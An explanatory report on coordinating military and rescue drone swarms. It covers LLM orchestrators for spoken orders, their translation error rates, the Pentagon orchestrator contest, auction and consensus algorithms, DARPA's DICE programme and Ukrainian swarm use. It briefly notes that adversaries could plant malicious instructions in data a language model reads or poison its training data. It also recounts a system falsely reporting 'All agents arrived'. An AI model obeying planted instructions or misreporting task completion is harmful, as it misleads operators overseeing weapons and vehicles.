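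Despite the delay, the central scheduler made better choices, and tasks finished sooner. The advantage grew when the drones differed in sensors and battery charge, and again when the researchers made a random 10% of them unreachable every few seconds. The scheduler could give an unreachable drone's task to another one. In the self-selecting fleet, the tasks that finished took 56% longer on average than under central control, and 18% of tasks never finished. However, drones in that fleet did not share their position or battery charge, so the comparison is weak evidence about vehicles that negotiate. The servers were also within 5 m of the router, and the drones stayed within about 50 m of it. The researchers did not test planner failure or enemy jamming of its links.

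The central scheduler in this experiment did not solve the assignment problem either, because it handled one task at a time. The same procedure, applied to the scores for A, B and C, finds the best total of 20 only if area 2 comes before area 1 on the list. If area 1 comes first, A takes it and the group's total is 17 at best. A central planner may have more information, but the quality of its assignments also depends on how it uses that information.

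### Orders in plain language

A planner needs scores, limits and deadlines in a fixed format, which operators have usually entered through menus and maps. An orchestrator is software that instead takes the commander's instruction, turns it into tasks for a mixed fleet, and tracks their execution. Most new designs use a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, but the idea predates chatbots. Strachan's *Team Players* describes a US Army research system called JUDI that used statistical classifiers to infer from speech what a soldier wanted a robot to do.

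The operator doesn't have to specify every detail of the mission. In *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), a study of 255 simulated missions with one to five drones, the example instruction is "I need to check the houses; one of them might be on fire", which doesn't specify a drone, a route or a particular house. The system's ground software plans the mission by writing a program, and a separate software agent for each drone checks possible incidents in the camera images.

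For military orders, Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who was then head of the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, wanted commanders to speak in terms of "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". He said so in the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026). Suppose an officer says: "Search all three areas by 1500, stay west of the river, and area 1 matters most." An orchestrator could process the order in these steps:

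1. Speech recognition turns the sound into text.
2. The language model sorts the text into a structured statement. The effect is a search of areas 1, 2 and 3, the limit is the river, the timing is 1500, and the priority is area 1.
3. The planner, or the language model itself, turns the statement into a plan that gives each vehicle a task.
4. Ordinary software checks the plan. Does each vehicle exist, has it enough fuel, and does any route cross the river?
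5. The officer looks at the plan and confirms or rejects it.
6. The software translates the plan into commands that each type of vehicle accepts.
7. A log keeps every version, from the recording to the commands and the reports that came back.

A misreading can enter at nearly every step, and different steps catch different ones.

| Where it enters | Example | What can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | "Fifteen" becomes "fifty" | Reading the text back to the officer |
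| Structured statement | "Matters most" becomes "search it first" | The officer, if the display shows the statement as well as the routes |
| Plan | Two vehicles get the same area | The software check |
| Plan | A valid task in the wrong valley | The officer, looking at a map |
| Machine commands | A height in feet goes to a vehicle that expects metres | Comparing the task each vehicle acknowledges with the plan |
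| Progress report | "Search complete" after one vehicle has dropped out | Comparing the report with the original order |

The log comes too late to prevent anything, but it lets investigators find out which step went wrong.

The phrase "area 1 matters most" is the hardest part of this order to check, because it has no single correct translation. One way to express it is to multiply all the area 1 scores by a weight *w*. Sending A to area 2 and B to area 1 is then worth 9*w* + 11, and the reverse is worth 10*w* + 7, which is better whenever *w* is greater than 4. If the language model sets *w* to 3, A goes to area 2, and if it sets *w* to 5, A goes to area 1. Both plans respect the river and the deadline, and no software check can determine which one the officer meant, because the order doesn't specify how much more area 1 matters. Strachan writes that language models "tend to fill in gaps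 and make assumptions", and the value of *w* is such an assumption. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs*, count ambiguous instructions among the main obstacles even for a single drone.

Formal logic helps with the precise parts of an order. Temporal logic is a notation for rules such as "never cross the river" or "search area 1 before area 2", and software can test a plan against such rules exactly. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) reports 100% accuracy on the ordering of tasks with this method, and 86% fewer infeasible plans when the language model could also look up relevant knowledge and plan in several stages. The logic guarantees only that the plan obeys the formula, so a plan can pass the test and still break the intended rule if the language model wrote the wrong formula.

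The remaining safeguard is the operator who confirms the plan. *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025) describes software that passes instructions to the drones only after the operator explicitly approves them, and that treats the reason for any rejection as a constraint on the next plan. An operator may still approve a plan without noticing an error in it, so this step can't achieve what the paper claims, which is "completely mitigating the risk of LLM-introduced errors during execution". Operators are more likely to miss errors when they have to work quickly. In the largest experiment with temporal logic, the system handled 41 tasks and took in 140 human revisions in 11 minutes, or about one every five seconds. Few people could study a map properly at that rate, which is one of the limits on how many vehicles a person can supervise.

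Language models can also be slow. In trials with one simulated robot, *From Language to Action* (2026) found that the most successful model, Claude 4 Sonnet, took between 30 and 150 seconds to answer each request. A drone at 30 m/s flies between 0.9 and 4.5 km in that time. Newer models may well be quicker, but in these trials the language layer added far more delay than the scheduling that Hu and colleagues worried about. It therefore makes sense to use the language model when the order changes, and a conventional planner to re-plan in between.

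### How often the translation goes wrong

Tuzov, Vizitei and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control*, tested both a language model's translation of an operator's command into a "typed plan" and what happens afterwards. In their system, the plan may contain only a few kinds of action, such as moving a set of robots to a set of goals or assembling a formation. Fixed rules then correct certain known mistakes, and a separate program finds paths on which the robots do not collide.

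In the first experiment, which involved no robots, the team gave the language model 44 commands five times each and checked the resulting plans. Across five configurations that ran on a desktop computer, the pass rate ranged from 70.0% to 87.3%. In total, 259 of 1,100 plans failed, nearly one in four. The models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so larger ones might do better. However, the checks were lenient. One required the right robots and the right number of separate goals, but did not verify that the goals were in the places the command named.

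The second experiment used twenty simulated wheeled robots on a map of rooms. All 18 missions in the published series succeeded, 13 of them with a language model as the planner. Tuzov and colleagues make clear that this isn't a success rate. Two earlier missions had stalled with four of five tasks done, and the team replaced them with new runs after changing the software. The logs are more informative than the mission count because they record which mistakes the checks caught.

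In three of the 13 missions, the language model assigned a second robot to collect a load that already had a carrier. Each assignment was valid on its own, so the plan's format check accepted both. All three missions still finished, and the team has since added a rule that deletes the extra assignment. A planner that solves the assignment problem could not make this mistake, because it allows only one vehicle per task.

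Another operator asked for a column, and the first plan correctly placed the robots one behind the other. When the operator repeated the request later in the session, the plan placed them side by side in a line about 4.5 m across. This plan passed the format check because a line is also a valid formation, and the robots formed up. The path planner then did not move them because it found no route for a formation that wide. Nothing had detected that the shape was wrong, so in open country the robots would probably have driven off in the wrong formation.

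In the most worrying record, the software reported "All agents arrived" while robot 0, which the operator had included in the order, was still at its starting point. During an earlier re-plan, the system had dropped robot 0 from the list it used to check arrivals, and every robot still on the list had arrived. An operator who trusted the message would have believed that the order was complete.

A second study, *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026), helps show how many errors get through a feasibility check. A language model translated missions into formal specifications, and a conventional tool then tried to produce working control instructions from them. With GPT-5, the best of three models, the tool succeeded for 91.4% of missions. Scripts and human inspectors then compared the results with the original instructions, and 87.9% of missions passed. The paper calls this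 gap small, but it means that about one in 26 of the working plans passed the feasibility check despite doing something other than what the person had asked.

Giving the language model less to do seems to help. In *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*, Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues (2026) had six models run simulated drone missions from take-off to completion without human help. The missions included covering an area, holding a formation and collecting data for irrigation. The models controlled the drones by calling a fixed set of functions, such as "take off" or "go to", and received reports from the drones. Even simple missions were unreliable when the models had to work everything out themselves. Results improved substantially when the researchers added task-specific planning tools and automatic prompts, triggered when, for example, a model tried to stop before the job was finished. A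 published positioning algorithm usually improved area coverage, though not for every model. The models date from around the end of 2025 and newer ones may need less support, but there is still little reason to make a language model divide up an area when an ordinary algorithm does it exactly.

All of these experiments took place on computers, with no enemy and mostly with cooperative operators. Strachan warns that an opponent could hide malicious instructions in the data that a language model reads, or poison its training data, and thinks such attacks may require less skill than conventional hacking.

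### The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge

The Pentagon has been paying companies to build this language layer. On 13 January 2026, its Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, launched a contest with the Navy and Donovan's group for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. The contest offered up to $100 million in awards and gave companies until 25 January to apply. It runs in "sprints" of increasing difficulty. The unit admits companies only before the first sprint and drops any that fail one. Those that perform well are to move straight to follow-on contracts.

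The stated aim is software that can understand, task and coordinate whole fleets of vehicles of any make. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* explains that this is needed because commanders cannot spare a soldier for every drone and earlier Navy trials had used simple or choreographed manoeuvres. According to NextGen Defense, companies are to supply only software, which must work with existing vehicles after minimal changes.

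Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* quotes sample orders from the guidance for applicants. One is "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", a formation order much like the one that went wrong for Tuzov and colleagues. Another tells the vehicles to hold position, save their batteries and wait "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". That trigger condition means the officer has in effect written a new play in one sentence, without the review that a playbook gets before launch. The order also leaves out what the vehicles should do once the threat has crossed. The software has to ask, use a default or guess, and it may be unable to ask because, according to the guidance, links will come and go. The orchestrator may eventually have to run without access to distant servers. The guidance also requires realistic displays of what the operator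 can still reach, "preventing false assumptions of control". The message about robot 0 is an example of what that requirement is meant to prevent.

Manson reported in *SpaceX to compete in Pentagon contest for autonomous drone tech* (February 2026) that the contest had five phases, beginning with software and moving on to live vehicles. Later phases go well beyond moving vehicles, covering "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination". Several people familiar with the contest told her that some defence officials were alarmed at the prospect of chatbots in weapons platforms. They wanted generative AI only to translate orders, and they worried about spoken words turning into operational decisions with no human in the loop.

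OpenAI has reportedly set a similar limit on its own role. Its technology would only translate commanders' voice commands into digital instructions, according to two people cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). Manson cites a bid by Applied Intuition that limits OpenAI's contribution to the "mission control" element and excludes it from operating the swarm, integrating weapons and holding authority over targets. By contrast, SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI were expected to work on the entire project. Google's submission succeeded, but the company withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

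Restricting a language model to translation is sensible, and the experiments support it. The rule prevents errors such as the duplicate carriers, which arose when a model assigned the robots. But the model's choices in translation can still change the plan. Turning "matters most" into a weight of 5 rather than 3 sends A to a different area, and a similar choice with "neutralise the air defences first" could decide which site the first weapons hit. The rule therefore achieves little unless the officer sees the structured statement, including the numbers the model filled in, and the planner works from that statement alone.

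Even a published demonstration can leave it unclear whether a human or the software chooses the targets. The day after the contest opened, the Pentagon released a video of what looked like a related experiment, Swarm Forge, in which one leader drone directed three others against three simulated tanks. The planner was on board one of the aircraft. The video's narrator said the leader drone would identify what to hit. But Auterion, whose software coordinated the attack, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left only the details to the software.

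Manson described the orchestrator contest as a six-month competition, but it was still running on 19 November 2026, ten months after its launch. The Pentagon said that day that it was moving ahead with the project, ExecutiveGov reported. Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who helps lead preparations for a new US command for autonomous warfare, said that the software "places the operator at the center of autonomous operations". Evaluators are running live tests on the entries, and the Pentagon intends to publish the results once the competition ends. The evaluators are looking at whether the software reduces the operator's workload and can integrate different kinds of vehicle, but neither criterion measures how often it misreads an order.

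## Vehicles that divide the work among themselves

A, B and C can also divide the three areas without a central planner. Each vehicle knows its own scores but not the others', so the group has to reach a workable division by exchanging a few messages or by watching one another. Decades of research on this problem cover consensus procedures, auctions, flocking rules and, more recently, behaviour that vehicles learn in simulation.

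### Consensus on a shared value

Before they divide anything, vehicles often need to agree on a number, such as the wind speed or the time at which to meet. Consensus procedures can settle such a value as well as a division of tasks. Suppose A measures a wind of 9 m/s, B measures 6 and C measures 0. A and C are too far apart to hear each other, but both can hear B, so the radio links form a line, A–B–C. In each round, every vehicle sends its current estimate to its neighbours and then moves towards theirs:

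new *x*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ + *e* Σⱼ (*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ)

Here *x*ᵢ is vehicle *i*'s estimate, the sum covers its neighbours *j*, and *e* sets the size of the correction. B starts 3 below A and 6 above C, so its differences add up to 3 − 6 = −3. With *e* = 1/3, the correction is −1, and B moves from 6 to 5.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 5 | 3.7 |
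| 10 | 5.1 | 5 | 4.9 |

The estimates approach 5, the average of the three measurements, although A and C never exchange a message. The average of the estimates stays the same because A subtracts whatever B adds on account of A. After the first round, the remaining error shrinks by a third each round.

With fixed two-way links, the procedure converges on the average if a chain of links joins every vehicle to every other and *e* is positive but not too large. Any positive *e* below 1/*d* is small enough, where *d* is the largest number of neighbours that any vehicle has. B has two neighbours, so any positive value below 1/2 works here. The exact limit for this line is 2/3. At that value, each step moves B's estimate to the other side of the average by the same distance, so it keeps alternating between 6 and 4. At higher values the swings grow. If links come and go, the vehicles can still agree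 as long as the links that appear over each stretch of time together connect the whole group.

The vehicles can agree on a wrong value. If C measured 0 because it was flying behind a ridge, the group has settled on a wind that none of the vehicles is experiencing. A faulty C that kept transmitting 0 regardless of what its neighbour sent would also pull both others down to 0. Some consensus methods tolerate such a fault by having each vehicle discard the most extreme values it receives, but they need many more links than this line has.

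### How an auction divides the areas

Vehicles can divide the areas by bidding for them. Averaging doesn't work here, since there is no useful compromise between area 1 and area 3. A well-known method comes from *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009), which presents two related algorithms. In the simpler one, each vehicle takes a single task. The other, the consensus-based bundle algorithm, extends this to vehicles that each take several.

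Neither algorithm has an auctioneer. Each vehicle keeps a table of the highest bid it has received for each task and which vehicle made it. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (2026), which compares several such methods, sets out the rules for single tasks. A vehicle bids on the best task for which its bid beats the one in its table. It sends its neighbours only the entries that have changed, including bids it has received from others. It replaces an entry when it receives a higher bid, or an equal one that wins under a fixed tie-break rule. If its table shows that another vehicle has won its task, it gives up the task and bids again.

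With one area per vehicle and the links in a line, the search goes like this:

1. A bids 10 for area 1, B bids 9 for area 1, and C bids 5 for area 3.
2. B hears from both neighbours. A's 10 beats its 9, so B releases area 1.
3. B would score 3 in area 3, but C has already bid 5 there. Nobody has bid for area 2, so B bids 2.
4. B passes A's bid on to C and C's bid on to A, along with its own new bid. All three tables now match, and the auction ends.

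A takes area 1, B takes area 2 and C takes area 3, for a total of 17. Swapping the areas of A and B would give the best possible total, 20.

The auction loses those 3 points because a bid contains only the area's value to the bidder. A bids 10 for area 1 and wins it, although A has a good alternative in area 2 and B has none. After the auction, no vehicle can improve the total on its own. If A alone moved to area 2, it would duplicate B's work and the total would fall to 11. Only a swap would improve the total, and the auction rules include no step for considering one.

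Prices can close this gap. In an auction that Dimitri Bertsekas described in 1979, each area has a price, and a vehicle bids for the area where its score exceeds the price by the most. It raises that price until its next choice is about as good. A would raise the price of area 1 to about 4, the difference between its scores of 10 and 6. B would raise it to 6, because its next choice scores only 3. B therefore wins area 1, A moves to area 2, and the total is 20. When each vehicle takes one area, this method finds the best division to within an error that the designer can make as small as necessary. But a smaller error generally takes more rounds of bidding, and the guarantee doesn't apply to vehicles that visit several areas in turn.

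The group lost 3 points because the auction commits to the most attractive choice at each step and never revisits it. Any method that does this can make the same mistake, including the central scheduler that Hu and colleagues tested, so the loss is not due to the absence of a centre. The auction's advantage is that the vehicles can divide the work without sharing most of their information. A central planner needs all nine scores, or the data to calculate them, whereas A, B and C needed only four bids.

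### Bundles and the guarantee of half

In the bundle algorithm, each vehicle builds an ordered list of tasks. At each step it adds the task that would raise the value of its whole route the most, and it bids the amount of that increase. Suppose A may take two areas and adds area 1 first. The flight from there to area 2 is short, so A bids 5 for area 2. If another vehicle then outbids A for area 1, the bid of 5 is no longer valid, because A would be flying to area 2 from somewhere else. A therefore has to release area 2 as well. In general, a vehicle that loses a task also releases everything it added after that task, keeps what it added before, and bids again.

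Choi and colleagues proved that this process ends with no task assigned twice and a total value of at least half the optimum. In a fixed network, the maximum number of rounds is the number of tasks to assign multiplied by the number of links between the two vehicles furthest apart in the network. For A, B and C that is 3 × 2 = 6 rounds. The guarantee of half the optimum depends on accurate scores and on diminishing returns, which means that taking on one task must never make another more valuable to the same vehicle. If the vehicles have inconsistent information, they still assign no task twice, but the real value of the assignment may be less than half the optimum.

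A result of 17 out of 20 is 85% of the optimum, well above the floor, but other scores can bring the result closer to it. Suppose A scores 10 in area 1 and 9 in area 2, while B scores 9 in area 1 and nothing in area 2. The auction sends A to area 1 and achieves a total of 10, when sending A to area 2 and B to area 1 would have achieved 18. That might be tolerable in a search, but in an attack, half the achievable damage may leave an air defence working, and a commander can't tell from the auction how much better the group could have done.

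The requirement of diminishing returns is also easy to violate. Two photographs of a hiker from opposite sides may be useful only as a pair, so the second becomes more valuable once a vehicle has agreed to take the first. *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026) describes this problem for satellites that divide observations among themselves using scheduling software whose scores do not always diminish. Its remedy is to "warp" the bids. A common way to do this is to cap each new bid at the level of the vehicle's earlier ones, which lets the group reach agreement again, but on something other than the true scores. Running the exchange of bids to its normal stopping condition would also have left too little computing time for the scheduling itself.

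How far the bundle algorithm falls short of the optimum in practice depends on the tasks. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) compares it with an auction in which robots bid for clusters of neighbouring tasks to keep the team's total travel short. Bidding for clusters brought the result closer to the optimum by a median of 13 to 16 percentage points. A robot that adds one attractive task at a time can end up zigzagging across the map, while travel within a cluster is short. The cluster method also needed fewer rounds, because a single bid decides who gets a whole cluster. In all the configurations tested, it stayed above roughly 90% of the optimum and finished within 14 rounds. The method suits tasks that lie close together and would help less if A, B and C had only three distant areas to divide.

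### Flocking and other local rules

Vehicles can also coordinate without bids by reacting to whatever is near them, and flocking is the classic example. Craig Reynolds, a computer animator, showed in 1987 that simulated birds form a convincing flock if each follows three rules: keep some distance from its neighbours, match their speed and direction, and stay close to them. The matching rule is consensus applied to velocity. If A, B and C fly in the same direction at 9, 6 and 0 m/s and correct their speeds with *e* = 1/3, their speeds go through the same values as in the wind example and settle at 5 m/s. The speeds can also oscillate in the same way if the vehicles correct too strongly, and delayed or inaccurate position data make that more likely.

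Vásárhelyi's team used this approach to fly 50 to 100 quadcopters outdoors, applying it to both bird-like flocking and dense traffic. The operator sets only a few parameters for the whole group, such as the area of operation and the preferred speed, and treats the drones as interchangeable. Vásárhelyi calls the result only "locally rational", because each drone does what makes sense among its neighbours and no one checks whether the overall arrangement is good.

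The flights are good evidence that about a hundred real drones can share the same airspace without a controller. The figure of 5,000 comes from simulation, where the researchers choose the radio delays and sensor errors, so it should not count as demonstrated. The experiments also tested movement, and a flock can hold together perfectly while leaving area 2 unsearched.

Dividing tasks by local rules takes more care, because a rule that sounds reasonable can produce an outcome nobody would have planned. Suppose vehicles A, B and C each start in the area where they score highest, and any vehicle that finds another in its area leaves for whichever of the other two areas it scores higher in. A and B meet in area 1 and both leave. A goes to area 2 and stays there. B goes to area 3, where it meets C, and both leave for area 1. They meet again there, return to area 3, and keep moving between the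 two areas until their batteries run low.

A random wait before leaving breaks the loop, because the vehicle that leaves first frees the area for the other. If either vehicle in a pair is equally likely to leave first, the group ends up with the best division, worth 20, three times out of four, and with a division worth only 12 the rest of the time. The average is 18, compared with 17 for the auction, and the vehicles don't have to bid. This average doesn't account for the time they waste flying back and forth. An officer who launches the group also cannot know in advance which of the two divisions it will end up with.

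Some weapons in service use very simple rules of this kind. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* gives the example of Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile that entered service more than twenty years ago. Crews can fire it in salvoes in which the first missile attacks the highest-priority target, the second attacks the next, and so on. Russia's V2U attack drones also react to their neighbours. The colour of each drone's wings determines its place in the order of attack. If the second drone sees the first one miss, it takes over that target. The drones need no radio for this, but each must keep the one ahead in view. A drone that loses sight of the one ahead may attack too early and lead those behind it to do the same.

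### Why the best decentralised plan is so hard to compute

Auctions and local rules are shortcuts. Mathematicians can define the best possible behaviour for a group whose members see different things, but it is hard to compute. Chen and colleagues note that the standard model for cooperating vehicles is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). It consists of the possible states of the world, the actions open to each vehicle, the probabilities with which actions change the state, what each vehicle observes, and one reward for the whole group. A solution gives each vehicle a policy, a rule that specifies an action for every sequence of observations the vehicle might have made.

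The number of policies grows rapidly with the number of decisions. Suppose a vehicle can observe only "person" or "nothing" and can only stay or move on. If it makes three decisions, with one observation between each decision and the next, it can face seven situations, one at the start, two after the first observation and four after the second. With two possible actions in each situation, it has 2⁷ = 128 policies, and three vehicles together have about 2 million combinations of policies. With five decisions, still far fewer than in a real search, each vehicle has 31 situations and about 2 billion policies, and the three together have about 10²⁸ combinations.

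Algorithms can avoid checking every combination, but there is a limit to how much time this can save. Bernstein, Givan, Immerman and Zilberstein proved in 2002 that the problem over a limited number of steps is NEXP-complete, even for two vehicles, so no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. This result is stronger than the one for allocating weapons to targets, where computer scientists only suspect that no fast exact method exists.

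The problem is difficult because the vehicles do not share everything they observe. If A, B and C shared every observation immediately, the group could keep a single estimate of the state of the world and act on it as a single planner would. Planning would still be hard, but the problem would belong to a class that experts believe is easier. Without sharing, A's best action depends on what B is about to do, which depends on what B has seen, which A does not know, and B has the same problem with A. Their policies therefore have to work together for every combination of observations the vehicles might have made.

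The proof applies to exact solutions in the worst case, which a small team with a working radio and a simple task may never encounter. It explains why nobody offers software that computes the best decentralised plan for a real mission, and why designers settle for bids, rules, or policies that a computer has found by trial and error.

### Policies learned in simulation

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, vehicles practise a task many thousands of times in simulation, and a program adjusts their policies, usually neural networks, so that actions that led to a better group result become more likely. Developers generally train the policies centrally, using another network, the critic, which receives data from the whole simulated scene and estimates how well the group will do. They then discard the critic and load each vehicle with its own policy, which uses only that vehicle's sensors and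 any messages it receives.

The critic is useful because a group reward does not show how much each vehicle contributed. Suppose B is searching area 1 and C is searching area 3. If A joins B in area 1, the group scores 15, and if A goes to area 2, it scores 20. By comparing these totals while keeping B and C fixed, the critic can credit A with 5 extra points for choosing area 2, even though A's own score is lower there. A can thus learn to accept a lower score for itself when this raises the group's total, a trade-off the auction could not represent.

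It may also fail to learn this. If B happened to settle in area 2 early in training, the same comparison would favour area 1 for A, and the policies could stabilise at 17, the same result as the auction. Training programs include random actions partly so that A and B will occasionally try the swap at the same time.

A trained policy is fast in flight because the vehicle runs its observations through the network once and acts, with no rounds of bidding. But because the policy learned in a simulator, it may respond badly to smoke, jamming or enemy behaviour that the simulator did not include. Developers also cannot read its rules directly, as they can with a behaviour tree, so it is much harder to verify.

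### DARPA's DICE programme

In 2026, DARPA opened a programme on this subject called Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence. DARPA's *DICE*, the programme page, describes a collective of AI agents that form teams by communicating directly with one another and stay on a mission for a long time. The agents run on large AI models, such as language models, and some may represent vehicles. The page excludes developing and deploying autonomous systems in the real world, and all demonstrations will take place in simulation. DARPA's *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE) Questions and Answers (Q&As)* (2026) allows proposals from a robotics perspective but rules out experiments with physical platforms and funding to buy them.

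DARPA's call for proposals, *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* (2026), sets targets for three phases. In the last column, *n* is the number of agents.

| Phase | Length | Agents | Messages | How messages may grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 months | 500 | 5,000 | with *n*² |
| 2 | 15 months | 5,000 | 50,000 | with *n* log *n* |
| 3 | 12 months | 100,000 | 1 million | ideally with *n* |

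The last column matters most to anyone who wants to use the results with radios. If each of 100,000 agents had to message every other agent, a single round would take about 10 billion messages. The third-phase target allows an average of ten messages per agent for the whole mission.

As one illustration, DARPA describes an auction that also breaks the mission into tasks. An agent that receives a mission can volunteer for all of it, bid for the part it can do and broadcast the rest, or pass the mission on if it has nothing to contribute. For example, if agent C were ordered to search three areas, it might bid for area 3 and broadcast "areas 1 and 2" to the others. When an agent fails, the group auctions only that agent's task again and keeps the rest of the plan. DARPA concedes that a naive version would need several rounds of messages. It also mentions multi-agent reinforcement learning,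 provided that the method scales, copes with situations outside its training and handles more than a small set of actions.

DARPA argues that central planning and scripted orchestration are too slow, rigid and predictable for future conflicts. Part of this argument applies only to orchestrators built on language models, which can handle only a limited amount of text and lose track of the mission as it grows. A conventional planner that uses the Hungarian method does not have this limit. The objection that the whole group depends on one machine applies to both.

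The programme accepts less predictable behaviour in exchange for decentralisation. DARPA's answers to bidders specify "statistical guarantees, not strict determinism", so the same starting conditions may lead to different behaviour, within bounds. Each agent is to have a local adaptor that detects and corrects drift from its role, to keep behaviour within those bounds. By the third phase, the agents should keep to their roles for 10,000 reasoning steps while an opponent feeds them misleading information. The programme also lets agents elect temporary leaders, so a group it counts as decentralised could look quite hierarchical at any given moment.

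Evaluators will concentrate on attacks against the agents' models and the information they receive rather than the network itself, so the results may be less informative about jamming than the references to contested environments suggest. Proposals were due on 25 August 2026, which means even the first nine-month phase cannot end before mid-2027.

### Swarmer and group control in Ukraine

The groups used in combat have been far smaller. The best-documented case involves software from Swarmer, a Ukrainian company. According to Cherevko's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025), the Wall Street Journal reported the software's use in early September 2025. To Vima carries the Journal's full article under the title *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*.

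In a typical attack on a trench, one reconnaissance drone flies with two drones that carry small bombs. An operator gives them a zone to search and the command to engage once they spot an enemy position. The reconnaissance drone maps a route for the other two, and the drones then decide among themselves which one drops its bombs and when. They can adapt if one runs low on battery. A Ukrainian officer told the Journal that the mission takes three people (a planner, a drone operator and a navigator) and would take nine without the software.

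A newsletter, *Drone Swarms Go to War*, adds that the software uses each bomber's distance to the target, remaining battery and munitions to decide when that bomber acts, and that the operator can transmit to the group only once a minute. Neither detail is in the Journal's article, so both deserve some caution. None of these accounts identifies the algorithm. A bid in an auction would combine those same three factors, but Swarmer's drones could instead be following a fixed order of precedence or doing something else.

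The reported group sizes vary a lot, mostly because some describe combat and others describe tests or plans.

| Drones in the group | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|
| 3 | The officer's usual number; his unit had used the software more than a hundred times |
| Up to 8 | The same officer, about other users |
| Up to 25 | Swarmer's chief executive, about tests |
| More than 100 | A test that Swarmer was preparing in 2025 |
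| 690 | The software's design limit, according to the newsletter |

The officer is a better source than the company, but he is a user describing his own unit, and his figure of eight is second-hand. Analysts told the Journal they had not previously heard of the technology being used regularly in combat. Bob Tollast, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute in London, said the operations fell short of what many would consider a full swarm, although even a little autonomous teamwork would be impressive. In late March 2026 the Straits Times still described a group of one scout and two bombers, with tests of up to 25. Eight is the largest combat group in any of these reports.

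Ukrainian officials have been more reserved than Swarmer. In May 2026, The Standard's *Sci-fi or battlefield reality* quoted Danylo Tsvok, head of the defence ministry's AI centre, as saying that drone swarms were "currently in the testing phase". Andrii Lebedenko, the deputy commander-in-chief, said that projects existed but were not large-scale. Swarmer's US chief executive, Alex Fink, said in the same article that the company had been deploying early swarm technology in combat since April 2024. These statements can all be true if a few units regularly use groups of three while the army as a whole does not. Swarmer also has a commercial reason to present its technology favourably to investors. It listed on the Nasdaq in March 2026 and raised about $15 million, according to 24 Kanal's *Рои дронов*.

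It is less clear who chooses the target. An order to search a zone and engage any enemy position found there leaves the software to recognise the position. But Swarmer told the Journal that a human ultimately decides whether to strike, and Fink said that the technology could not yet be trusted to judge "what's a valid target". He described two ways of working. In one, the drones fly to an area and human pilots take over for the attack. In the other, operators select the targets and the drones carry out the strikes. Neither quite matches the officer's account. Under the American definitions, the weapon's classification would depend on whether a person approves each particular target.

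The officer also described problems that the theory would predict. At one stage the drones exchanged so much information that they overloaded their network. The software makes each drone more expensive, which matters to an army that loses so many.

Other Ukrainian systems leave fewer decisions to the group. Pasika, from Sine Engineering, lets drones navigate to an area on their own and circle there, in radio contact with one another, until an operator tells them to strike targets he has identified. An operator in Ukraine's National Guard told the Straits Times that it had been very effective against massed assaults, which might have moved too fast for drones flown one at a time.

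In November 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence announced in *Multi-drone control* (2026) that it was working to scale up group control, which it said was already in use at the front. The ministry credits the technology with helping the Da Vinci Wolves battalion double its cargo deliveries within a month. The operator marks an area on a map, and the system calculates collision-free routes for the whole group. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS, while the operator switches between them and takes manual control for the last minutes of each flight. This reads much more like central planning followed by manual piloting than negotiation among the drones, which nothing in the description requires.

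## What each architecture does when links or vehicles are lost

An enemy can shoot down vehicles or jam their radios, and the two affect the architectures differently. In the three-vehicle search, scripted control and the central planner both begin with the best division, which puts A in area 2, B in area 1 and C in area 3 and is worth 20 points. The auction begins with A in area 1, B in area 2 and C in area 3, which is worth 17 points.

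### Losing a vehicle

Suppose B crashes shortly after launch, before it has searched anything. The script leaves A in area 2 and C in area 3, so the total falls to 11. A connected planner moves A to area 1 and gets 15, the most that A and C can achieve. If the planner's links have also failed, A never receives the new order and the total stays at 11. The auction had already sent A to area 1, so that group gets 15 without any reassignment.

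The auction's result would have been worse if A had crashed instead of B. The table shows the total after each possible loss. The last column gives the total when the surviving vehicles notice the loss and hold the auction again.

| Vehicle lost | Script, or planner without links | Connected planner | Auction held once | Auction held again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 14 | 7 | 14 |
| B | 11 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
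| C | 15 | 15 | 12 | 13 |
| Average | 13.3 | 14.7 | 11.3 | 14 |

If A crashes and the group doesn't repeat the auction, B keeps searching area 2 for 2 points while area 1, where B would score 9, goes unsearched. On average, an auction held only once does worse than the script. A decentralised group therefore has to keep checking which vehicles are still there and repeat the auction when one drops out.

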